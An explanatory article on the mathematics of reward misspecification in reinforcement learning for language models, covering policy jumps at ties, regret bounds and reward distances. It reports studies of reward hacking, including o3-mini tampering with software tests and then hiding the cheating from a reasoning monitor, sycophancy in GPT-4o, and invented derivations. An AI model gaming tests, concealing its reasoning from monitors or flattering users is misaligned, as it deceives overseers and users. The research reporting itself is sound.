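# How small errors in a reward signal affect trained behaviour

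## What does it mean for behaviour to depend continuously on the reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a separate procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After training a language model to continue text, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests, and solve mathematics and programming problems.

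The reward used in training is never exactly right. People who rate answers make mistakes and disagree with one another, programs that check answers misgrade some of them, and nobody can write down in full what a good answer is. Training on a slightly wrong reward might produce a slightly different model, or it might produce a very different one. The mathematical notion of continuity distinguishes these cases, but applying it requires specifying what "slightly wrong" and "slightly different" mean, since each has several meanings.

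### Policies and rewards

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y. The model itself is the policy, written π(y | x), because it assigns a probability to every possible response.

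The thermostat collects a reward at every step, so its designer has to decide how much later rewards count. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets this by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A reward ten steps ahead keeps about 35% of its value when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99. Language-model training usually scores the finished response once, so there is nothing to discount, and Lambert notes that implementations usually set γ = 1. Much of the older theory assumes a γ below 1.

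The *true reward*, r, is the score that would express exactly what the designers want. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives agreement with human preference, success in a proof checker and passing a suite of software tests as examples. The *proxy reward*, r̂, is the score that training actually uses, and it equals the true reward plus an error. Lambert recounts an incident that illustrates how the two can differ. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it so agreeable that it affirmed a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that give too much weight to support and too little to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour.

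The true reward is an idealisation. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the philosophical question of in what sense it exists, since nobody ever observes it directly. The idea is clear enough when the reward is for a formal proof, but when it is for a helpful tone, "true reward" is shorthand for a judgement the designers would endorse on reflection, and they may have no such judgement.

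Proxy rewards come mainly from two sources, reward models and verifiers. A *reward model* is a network that learns to score responses from human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns scores whose differences predict those picks. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A *verifier* is a program or model that marks an output right or wrong. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the verifier compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and returns 1 or 0.

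Because developers know that the proxy is imperfect, they rarely let training maximise it without restraint. They keep a copy of the model as it stood before the reward training, the *reference policy* π_ref, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The usual charge is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

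where the sum runs over all responses y. The quantity is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the new policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Its unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.37 nats. With the two policies swapped it is about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. Training then aims to maximise

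average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the *KL weight* β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to raise the proxy reward.

### Continuous and Lipschitz continuous

A function is continuous if one can keep the change in its output as small as one likes by keeping the change in its input small enough. This is a weak promise, because "small enough" may be very small indeed. *Lipschitz continuity* is stronger and sets a fixed rate of exchange. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that, for every pair of inputs,

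change in output ≤ L × change in input.

The square root function shows the difference. It is continuous at zero, but moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as far. This ratio grows without limit as the input step shrinks, so no single L works there.

Even if L exists, the inequality is uninformative when L is too large. If L is 1,000 and the reward error is 0.01, the inequality allows a change of up to 10, but a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1 can never change by more than 1.

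When we ask whether behaviour depends continuously on the reward, the input is a whole reward function and the output is some feature of the trained policy. The answer depends on how we measure an error spread over countless possible responses, and on which feature of the policy we examine.

### The score, the policy and the true reward

The *best achievable score* is the highest average reward any policy could earn under the reward in use. A designer may care about it when planning a training run because it limits how well the run can do. If it varies smoothly with the reward, a small error in the reward cannot make a task look far easier or harder than it is. In a game with exact rules, this score is almost all that matters. Xu (2025) observes in *The Policy Cliff* that in Go or chess the policy is simply a tool for getting good outcomes, and the path to the win is of little interest.

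The *policy itself* has to be compared separately, because very different policies can earn the same score. For example, one model might always answer in formal prose and another always in slang, with equal reward. The standard measure of how far apart two policies are is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. For a single prompt, it equals half the sum of |π₁(y) − π₂(y)| over all responses y. It ranges from 0, for identical policies, to 1, for policies with no response in common. The distance is 0.4 in the two-response example above and 1 for the formal and slang models.

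Xu argues that for language models the policy deserves attention in its own right, because users read the output. A reply that ignores the requested format or flatters the reader is a defect even if its score is high. The policy also matters for safety testing. Suppose testers find that a model gives harmful responses to 0.1% of a set of prompts, and its developers then retrain it with a slightly altered reward. If the new policy lies within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the old one on each prompt, the rate of harmful responses cannot exceed 1.1%. Without a bound of this kind, testers can infer little about the new model from the old test.

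Training optimises the proxy, but the designers care about the *true reward that the policy earns*, which is its average score under the reward they intended. The policy's *regret* is how far this score falls short of the best possible policy's. A policy can change a lot without adding any regret, for example by switching from formal prose to slang when the designer is indifferent between them. But if rewards stay within fixed limits, a small change in the policy, measured by total variation distance, can only change the true reward slightly. Requiring the policy to be stable is therefore stricter than requiring the true reward it earns to be stable.

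The best achievable score gives much weaker assurance because it does not show which policy reaches it. The true reward can fall while the proxy score is high, a stage of training known as *overoptimisation*.

### Errors that are small everywhere and errors that are small on average

The *uniform error*, written ε, is the largest gap between proxy and true reward over all prompts and outputs:

ε = max |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)|.

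Xu measures the distance ε between two reward functions as the largest difference between the scores they give to the same response. If ε is 0.01, the two scores for any response, however strange, differ by at most 0.01.

The *average error* is the mean gap over outputs drawn from some distribution, usually that of the training data or the reference policy. Theorists often square the gap before averaging. Huang and colleagues define a reward model's error as the expected value of (r̂ − r)² over responses from the reference policy, and say this is arguably the most common way to formulate the mismatch.

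A uniform bound on the reward error also bounds the average error, but a small average error still allows large errors on rare outputs. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on every response except one, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand times and the model overrates by 0.9. The average error is 0.0009, while the uniform error is 0.9. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well, so a response that was rare in the data can become common in the trained policy. The average error under the reference policy then no longer describes the error on the trained policy's outputs.

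If a verifier's marks and the true marks are all 0 or 1, a single wrong mark anywhere makes the uniform error 1, the maximum. A small error in a verifier can then only mean a low rate of mistakes, which is an average.

Both measures of error are meaningful only when the reward's scale is fixed. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt creates a uniform error, and multiplying every score by a positive number changes the squared error, but neither changes which response is best. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* makes this point about best-of-N sampling, in which a model draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Rescaling the reward changes the measured error but not which response is selected. Under a KL penalty, however, rescaling the reward matters unless β changes in proportion, because β sets how much reward is needed to offset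 each unit of KL divergence.

In practice, developers test reward models only for average performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they mainly measure accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the right order. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a typical test. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must give its highest score to the one good response among four. The final score is an unweighted average over six domains, including mathematics, factuality and safety.

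Accuracy is related to average error but differs from it, because accuracy counts wrong orderings and ignores how wide the gaps are. It also depends on a fixed set of responses, whereas training applies the reward to whatever the current policy produces. Malik and colleagues themselves caution that choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score does not ensure a good model after training, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) still treats the link between benchmark scores and performance after training as a fundamental question.

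No comparable test of uniform error exists for open-ended text, and it is hard to see how one could. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of just 100 tokens. Searching for bad cases can only show that the uniform error is at least as large as the worst error found, since there may be larger errors among the untested responses.

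### The optimum and the training run

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact optimum, a policy that depends only on the proxy reward, the reference policy and β. Mathematical continuity results mostly concern this ideal policy. A real training run starts from the reference policy and, for a limited number of steps, samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model's parameters slightly. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for this training, optimises the objective only approximately.

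Training can end far from the optimum for reasons unrelated to error in the reward. If the starting model practically never produces a correct answer, a verifier returns 0 for every sample and training has nothing to reinforce, as Clay and colleagues explain. The same reward can work well with a different starting model. A reward model can also rank every pair of responses correctly and still give nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues argue that training then progresses extremely slowly.

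Chance also affects trained behaviour. Xu analyses exact optima, but acknowledges that random sampling during training constantly disturbs the policy and contributes to differences between runs. Lambert advises developers to repeat their best settings with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), because the seed can meaningfully affect the final model. Measurement is noisy too. In figures Lambert gives from the Olmo 3 project, repeated evaluations of the same models had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

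A short training run may stop long before it reaches the optimal policy, so a proof that the optimal policy changes abruptly with a small change in the reward does not show that the trained behaviour will too. Two runs can also end far apart even when the optimal policy changes smoothly. If two models trained on slightly different rewards behave differently, the difference is evidence about the reward only if it is larger than a change of random seed would produce.

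Training a model from human judgement involves five stages: preference data, reward, objective, training run and the resulting behaviour. People compare responses, a reward model turns the comparisons into scores, designers combine the scores with a constraint, and an algorithm optimises the combined objective for a limited time. When a verifier supplies the scores, the process starts at the reward. An error can enter at any of the first four stages, and each later stage may reduce or magnify its effect on behaviour.

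## Why can the best policy jump when the reward barely moves?

Suppose a model can give either of two answers to a prompt. Answer A has a true reward of 1.00 and answer B has 0.99. If nothing restrains the training, the best policy gives answer A every time. Suppose the proxy reward is correct for A but 0.02 too high for B, so that B scores 1.01. The best policy under the proxy then gives answer B every time. An error of at most 0.02 on either answer has moved the policy by a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible, but lowered the true reward by only 0.01.

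The best policy switches abruptly from "always A" to "always B" when the error on B passes 0.01. At exactly 0.01 the answers tie, and any mixture of them is optimal. The best achievable score, however, changes continuously. It stays at 1.00 up to the tie and then rises at the same rate as the error.

### Smooth values, abrupt choices

Xu analyses the general case in a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. In each state the policy takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds one token. The *value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

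Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · average of max Q(s′, a′),

where the average runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest value in every state.

Optimal values are Lipschitz continuous in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ). If two rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, the difference can enter at every step, and the discounted differences add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The constant is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the formula divides by zero. But if the model receives a single score at the end of its response, the error enters only once, so the optimal values still change by at most ε.

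The jump happens at the next step, when the policy picks the action with the highest value. Xu shows that the set of best actions is *upper hemicontinuous* in the reward. With a finite list of actions, this means that a small enough change in the reward cannot turn an inferior action into a best one. But the set is not *lower hemicontinuous*, so an arbitrarily small change can remove an action from it. For example, if actions A and B both score 1.00, the set is {A, B}, and adding 0.0001 to B's score shrinks it to {B}.

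Xu proves that the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action and still has one under all nearby rewards. Since tokens come from a finite list, a policy that always takes the best one cannot change gradually, so continuity here means that a small enough error leaves the policy unchanged. The two-answer example meets this condition at the true reward, where A is the only best answer. The policy jumps where the two answers tie, 0.01 away, and an error of 0.02 is enough to cross that point.

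Where two actions a₁ and a₂ tie, any rule that picks a single best action produces a jump. The proof has to deal with a complication: changing the reward in one state also changes the values of the states that lead there, which might disturb other choices. Xu therefore works backwards. Start from the original values, raise the value of a₂ in the tied state by a small amount h, and leave the other tied actions alone. Then rearrange the Bellman equation to find the reward that would produce these new values:

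R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · average of max Q(s′, a′).

This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)h, which goes to zero as h does. But for every positive h, a₂ is the only best action in that state, so a policy that took a₁ must switch to a₂ to remain optimal.

Dividing the probability evenly among the tied actions does not remove the jump. With m tied actions, each has probability 1/m before the change, and one has probability 1 afterwards. The total variation distance between the two policies is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness in the policy, restores Lipschitz continuity.

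### How large a gap protects the policy

A policy is safe from such jumps if its best action leads by enough. The *action gap*, g, is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. If an error moves every value by at most d, the best action can lose d while its rival gains d, so their order is safe as long as 2d is less than g. Since d is at most ε/(1 − γ), the best action stays the same whenever

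ε < g(1 − γ)/2.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves this as a lemma, assuming the gap holds in every state. The two-answer example has a single decision, so γ has no effect, and the gap is 0.01. The criterion therefore guarantees that errors below 0.005 are harmless. The factor of 2 allows for an error that both lowers A's reward and raises B's. When only B's reward is wrong, the limit is 0.01. The limit is stricter for long sequences of rewarded steps. With a gap of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the criterion covers errors only up to 0.0005.

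According to *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a slight shift in values can change the best action only in states where the top actions have nearly equal values. In text, a change at one such state can alter the rest of the reply. For example, the openings "Yes" and "It depends" may have almost equal values because a good reply can follow either, so a tiny error can reverse the choice between them.

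*IncentRL* (2026) derives a similar condition for a penalty that a designer adds on purpose. A penalty can only lower values, so the factor of 2 disappears, and a penalty of at most c per step preserves the best actions if c/(1 − γ) is less than the gap. The paper adds that the condition can certify this in practice only if the designer knows the gap and the bound on the penalty. The criterion for reward errors has the same problem. A designer can use the gap under the proxy reward in place of the unknown gap under the true one, because the argument still holds when the two rewards are swapped. But the criterion also needs a bound on the uniform error, which nobody can measure for open-ended text.

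### Why a harmless-looking jump can do damage

In the two-answer example, the policy changes completely but loses little true reward. A small uniform error can reverse the ranking of two answers only if their true rewards were close, so switching between them cannot reduce the true reward by much (the next section shows how much).

A jump becomes harmful when the training reward leaves out something the designers value. Suppose a verifier checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. One response derives the answer honestly, while another guesses it and then invents a derivation. Both score 1, but the designers would value the first at 1 and the second at 0.5. If a change to the reward adds 0.01 to the second response, the best policy moves to it and the true reward falls by 0.5.

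The change of 0.01 decided the outcome, but the proxy's reward for the invented derivation was already off by 0.5. The two versions of the training reward differ only slightly from each other, and both are far from the true reward. Much of the concern about unstable policies is about this situation, in which a developer slightly revises an incomplete reward and behaviour changes in a way that neither version measured.

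Xu formalises incomplete rewards by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing component. Xu proves that a policy that is optimal for the training reward earns less than the best achievable true reward if, in some state it reaches, another action is also optimal for the training reward and would improve the policy's score for the missing component. The result is what Xu calls a "clever slacker", a model that gives correct answers but ignores the requested format or length because following those instructions earns nothing. This can happen without any change in the reward, because the training reward doesn't distinguish between the two actions and the algorithm may settle on the worse one.

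Developers can exploit the same sensitivity. Xu proves that whenever two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make the preferred one strictly better. If a reward for correctness scores free text and a structured format equally, a small bonus for the structured format makes it the only optimal choice. Similarly, a small penalty per token makes concise reasoning strictly better than longer reasoning that also reaches the right answer.

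Xu's example of a deliberate tie-breaker is a length-control method from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025). Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the response misses a target length. The trained models kept to the requested lengths and answered more accurately than a baseline with a hard token limit. The penalty is small for small misses, but at about 3,333 tokens it equals the whole reward for a correct answer. Much smaller misses can also outweigh a gain in accuracy, because training compares average scores. If running 100 tokens over the target raises the chance of a correct answer from 93% to 95%, the response gains 0.02 on average but loses 0.03 to the penalty, so the optimal policy gives up the extra accuracy. A bonus or penalty is purely a tie-breaker only while it is smaller than the differences in the main reward that the designer wants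 to preserve.

### Are ties common enough to matter?

An obvious objection is that exact ties are coincidences. If rewards are real numbers with some randomness in them, two actions will almost never have precisely the same value. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* gives this intuition a precise form. Add an independent random number between 0 and ω to every reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state then has an action gap of at least

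ωδ(1 − γ) / (3 |S| |A|²),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Exact ties do disappear, but the guarantee is extremely weak for language. With noise of up to 1, γ = 0.9, a confidence of 90% and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the guaranteed gap is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for a single state, and less for more states. The real gaps may be much larger, but randomness alone does not ensure it.

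The objection fails for verifiers whose reward can only be 0 or 1, because all correct responses then tie exactly, however differently they reason. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that the language of a model's reasoning can then move arbitrarily far from human language, measured by KL divergence, while its average reward never falls. Training models to imitate written solutions puts a limit on this drift. The theorem shows that a reward for final answers permits drift, but Sullivan and Koller note that such a reward does not by itself cause it.

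The researchers trained three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on school-level mathematics problems. They trained each model by reinforcement learning and by imitation, with five random seeds for each method. To test whether runs had changed in the same way, they cut reasoning texts short and had the other runs of the same kind guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-learning runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than the imitation runs were. Every run had the same reward, so the seed alone had sent them in different directions. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. Before training, it already answered about 61% of the problems correctly, against 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. When policies tie on reward, training runs can therefore diverge, but a model that can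 already do the task may stay close to where it started.

Reward models are a different case because their scores are finely graded. The usual reply to the objection is that near-ties are common in language, where many phrasings are about equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports half of this reply with an example in which the true rewards tie but the proxy scores are far apart. The prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, and any champion in any event is a correct answer. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3, Barbora Strýcová −1.7, Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4 and Robert Farah −19.3, although all four won titles. Jack Sock, who did not win one, scored −18.8, higher than Farah.

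The researchers tested four reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 that includes questions with several right answers. The models scored a right answer clearly above a wrong one in 93–99% of comparisons. But they gave two answers of equal quality similar scores, within 10% of the spread for that prompt, in only 35–45% of cases. The test treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so some of the differences between their scores may be justified.

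These figures partly weaken and partly support the argument about ties. If a reward model scores two equally good answers far apart, a slight change to its scores will not reverse their order. The optimal policy is then stable, but it favours one answer for no good reason, and a reward model trained on other data might favour the other.

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether such preferences affect training. They built reward models from two kinds of comparison. In most pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly". With the 20% mixture, policies first improved at following instructions, then hedged more and more and became less correct. The preference for hedging should only have decided between equally correct answers, but it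 had begun to outweigh correctness. One model answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" after 32 steps, and by step 112 its reply used "possibly" throughout. With the 10% mixture, correctness still declined, but less dramatically.

Their remedy was to create ties on purpose by grouping responses whose scores were too close to distinguish reliably and giving each group a single whole-number reward. Policies trained on these coarser rewards hedged less and kept their accuracy, so ties are evidently not harmful in themselves. When correct answers receive the same reward, training has less to exploit, and in practice the starting model has more influence on which answer appears.

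### Xu's experiments and case studies

Xu tested the theory directly in one set of experiments, starting from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. Training used prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each class. Xu trained Model-1 and Model-2 on the same data in the same proportions, and the only difference was a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but its data lacked about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. The policies produced eight responses per prompt, and the KL weight was 0.001, which is a light restraint.

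Xu reports that both changes led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. Xu regards this as strong evidence that policies are brittle, but the evidence is weaker than that. Xu presents the benchmark scores in a chart without stating how much the reward changed, so readers can't compare the size of the cause with the size of the effect. Xu also doesn't describe repeated runs with different seeds. Two training frameworks gave comparable learning curves and final performance, which is somewhat reassuring, but Xu doesn't quantify the agreement. Removing prompts also changes the data, and it changes the reward only indirectly. In an appendix, Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

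The rest of the paper's evidence comes from other people's experiments, which Xu reinterprets. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with software tests when its grader checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. A related experiment added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as suspicious. The model solved more tasks honestly, but when it did cheat, its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. Xu sees this as a jump from one strategy to another, but acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown.

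Other cases illustrate incomplete rewards more than jumps. Fu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning problems and raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of responses that met every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. In work by Wen and colleagues (2024), training on human preferences raised human evaluators' ratings of performance by 9.4 points, while actual performance fell by 1.8. Xu also discusses experiments in which Liang and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture of training data, but calls them suggestive because the corresponding change in reward is unclear.

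All these results are consistent with both the theory and the ordinary idea that a badly incomplete reward produces bad behaviour. They don't favour either explanation, because none of the studies changed a reward by a small, known amount. A proper test would hold the model, data and algorithm fixed, change the reward by several measured amounts, and repeat each run with several seeds.

### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

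In earlier experiments, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found sudden changes in behaviour by varying the agent and keeping the reward fixed. They trained agents in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others replaced the intended measure with a different one, and one monitored only part of the road network. In the main experiments, they enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

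For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, three in traffic control and one in the COVID task, the fall was abrupt and came with a new kind of behaviour, which the researchers call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which briefly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept moving, but the passengers on the slip road could not complete their commutes.

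The mathematics resembles Xu's, but the cause is different. The optimal policy is the highest-scoring one that the agent can represent and find. A larger network has more policies available, and when one of them scores higher, the optimum can move to it even though the reward has not changed. The experiments show that a reward that has worked well with weak agents can fail suddenly with stronger ones. In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation even where the true reward fell, so correlation gave little protection. Because the reward stayed the same, the experiments do not show that a small reward error causes a jump, and several of the errors were not small.

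Later work has found something similar in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied reward hacking on programming tasks. A model hacks a reward when it earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's flaws. In one environment, visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size that also showed signs of modelling the evaluator when researchers probed them directly. Abrupt changes can also be improvements. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examined best-of-N sampling, where a larger N means stronger selection by the proxy. In some cases, the true reward stayed flat or fell as N rose through low and moderate values, then increased suddenly at high values.

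## How much true reward can a small error cost?

The best policy can jump when the reward barely moves, but if the error is small on every output, the jump can cost only a limited amount of true reward. To see why, write J(π) for the average discounted total that a policy π earns under the true reward, and Ĵ(π) for its total under the proxy. If the two rewards never differ by more than ε at any step, the two totals differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), the limit already given for optimal values, and this holds for every policy. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the proxy. Then

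J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

The outer inequalities each switch between the true reward and the proxy, which changes a policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one holds because π̂ is optimal under the proxy. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the policy loses at most 2 in total true reward, out of a possible 100 if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. A language model that receives one score per response loses at most 2ε.

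No tighter limit holds without further assumptions. Suppose answer A is worth 1.000 and answer B 0.961, and the proxy underrates A by 0.02 and overrates B by 0.02. The proxy then scores B at 0.981 and A at 0.980, so the policy chooses B and loses 0.039 of true reward, just under the limit of 0.04.

The same reasoning applies to training that stops before the optimum. If one policy scores at least as high as another under the proxy, its true total reward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) lower. So if training raises the proxy score, the true total cannot fall by more than this amount from its starting value, however long training continues.

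Whether a loss of 2 is small depends on how much reward there was to earn. Suppose an agent earns a true reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing at any other step. No policy can earn more than 1, so a limit of 2 allows the agent to lose all of it. The agent can in fact lose that much, because collecting a spurious 0.01 at every step also gives a total of 1 when γ = 0.99, so it has no reason to prefer the goal.

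### Why a small average error guarantees nothing

Take again a reward model that is right about every response except one, but make the mistake rarer and larger. The reference policy now produces the response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10. All true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and this response's is 0. The mistake adds only 0.00001 to the average error. If nothing restrains the training, the optimal policy gives this response every time, because a score of 10 beats every other score, and the true reward falls to 0. (A KL penalty changes the calculation, as a later section shows.)

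A stricter limit on average error would not help. If the limit is a thousand times lower, a response a thousand times rarer can do the same damage. Testers are also unlikely to notice the mistake, because a sample of 100,000 responses from the reference policy has only about a 10% chance of containing the mis-scored response.

The missing condition is *coverage*, which describes how well the data include the outputs that the trained policy will produce. One way to measure it is to find the response whose probability rises most between the data distribution D and the policy π:

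C(π) = max π(y) / D(y).

Each response's contribution to the average error can grow by at most a factor of C(π), so the average error on the policy's own outputs is at most C(π) times the average error on the data. In the example, D is the reference policy and C(π) is one million, so the bound is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, which equals the actual error.

Coverage turns a small average error into a limit on regret. If δ is the average error on the data, the steps used for the uniform bound give

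regret ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) · δ.

If neither policy makes any response more than twice as likely as it is in the data, an average error of 0.01 can reduce true reward by at most 0.04. But the trained policy π̂ depends on the proxy, including its mistakes, so developers can't know how well the data cover π̂ until they have trained it.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

The numerical difference between two reward functions can overstate or understate how differently they rank policies. Rescaling, as noted earlier, changes the measured error but not the ranking. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 0.001 and 0, and the proxy gives them −0.001 and 0. The largest error is only 0.002, but the proxy ranks the worse answer higher,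 so choosing by the proxy loses all the available true reward.

*Potential shaping* also changes the rewards without changing how policies rank. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. In a maze, for example, a designer might give an agent points for entering a corridor and take them back when it leaves. Over a whole path, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount.

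One way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. This takes a lot of compute, and good behaviour in the test can hide an error in the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly while it can reach A. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

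Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance between the rewards themselves, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The calculation first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average runs over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping has lowered R(s, a, s′) by some amount because of Φ(s), it has lowered the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction restores the difference. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and converts it to a distance,

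√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If two rewards are a distance d apart, a policy that is optimal for one loses at most

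16K · ‖R‖ · d / (1 − γ)

under the other, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward used to judge the policies. K is a coverage constant. It has to be large enough that neither optimal policy ever makes a transition more than K times as likely as it is in the chosen distribution. If that distribution is uniform, K need not exceed the square of the number of states times the number of actions. For a maze with 100 states and 4 actions, that ceiling is 40,000. With γ = 0.99, the number multiplying ‖R‖ · d is then 64 million, so the guarantee is meaningful only for extremely small distances.

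The one-in-a-million response shows why K matters. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.999, and the corresponding distance is about 0.025. The reward model looks excellent by this measure, but K is at least a million for a policy that always gives the overrated response.

### What STARC adds to EPIC

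Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, later criticised EPIC for judging regret against the size of the reward, ‖R‖, which can be very large even when the agent's choices make little difference to its total reward. Suppose that after every action a coin toss sends the agent to a state worth +100 or −100, and the agent controls only a bonus of 0.01 for choosing action A instead of B. A proxy that values those states correctly but gives the bonus to B is almost perfectly correlated with the true reward, so its EPIC distance is close to zero. Yet the best policy under that proxy earns the lowest possible expected true reward.

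STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoids this problem in three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping, and average the reward over the possible next states. The coin toss disappears because its average is the same for every action.
2. Divide the result by a measure of its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

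The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret for every distance in the family. Whenever the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (highest J − lowest J) · d,

where d is the distance between the rewards, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen version of STARC. The term in brackets is the whole range of true reward that policies can earn, so the bound limits the share of this range that optimising the proxy can lose.

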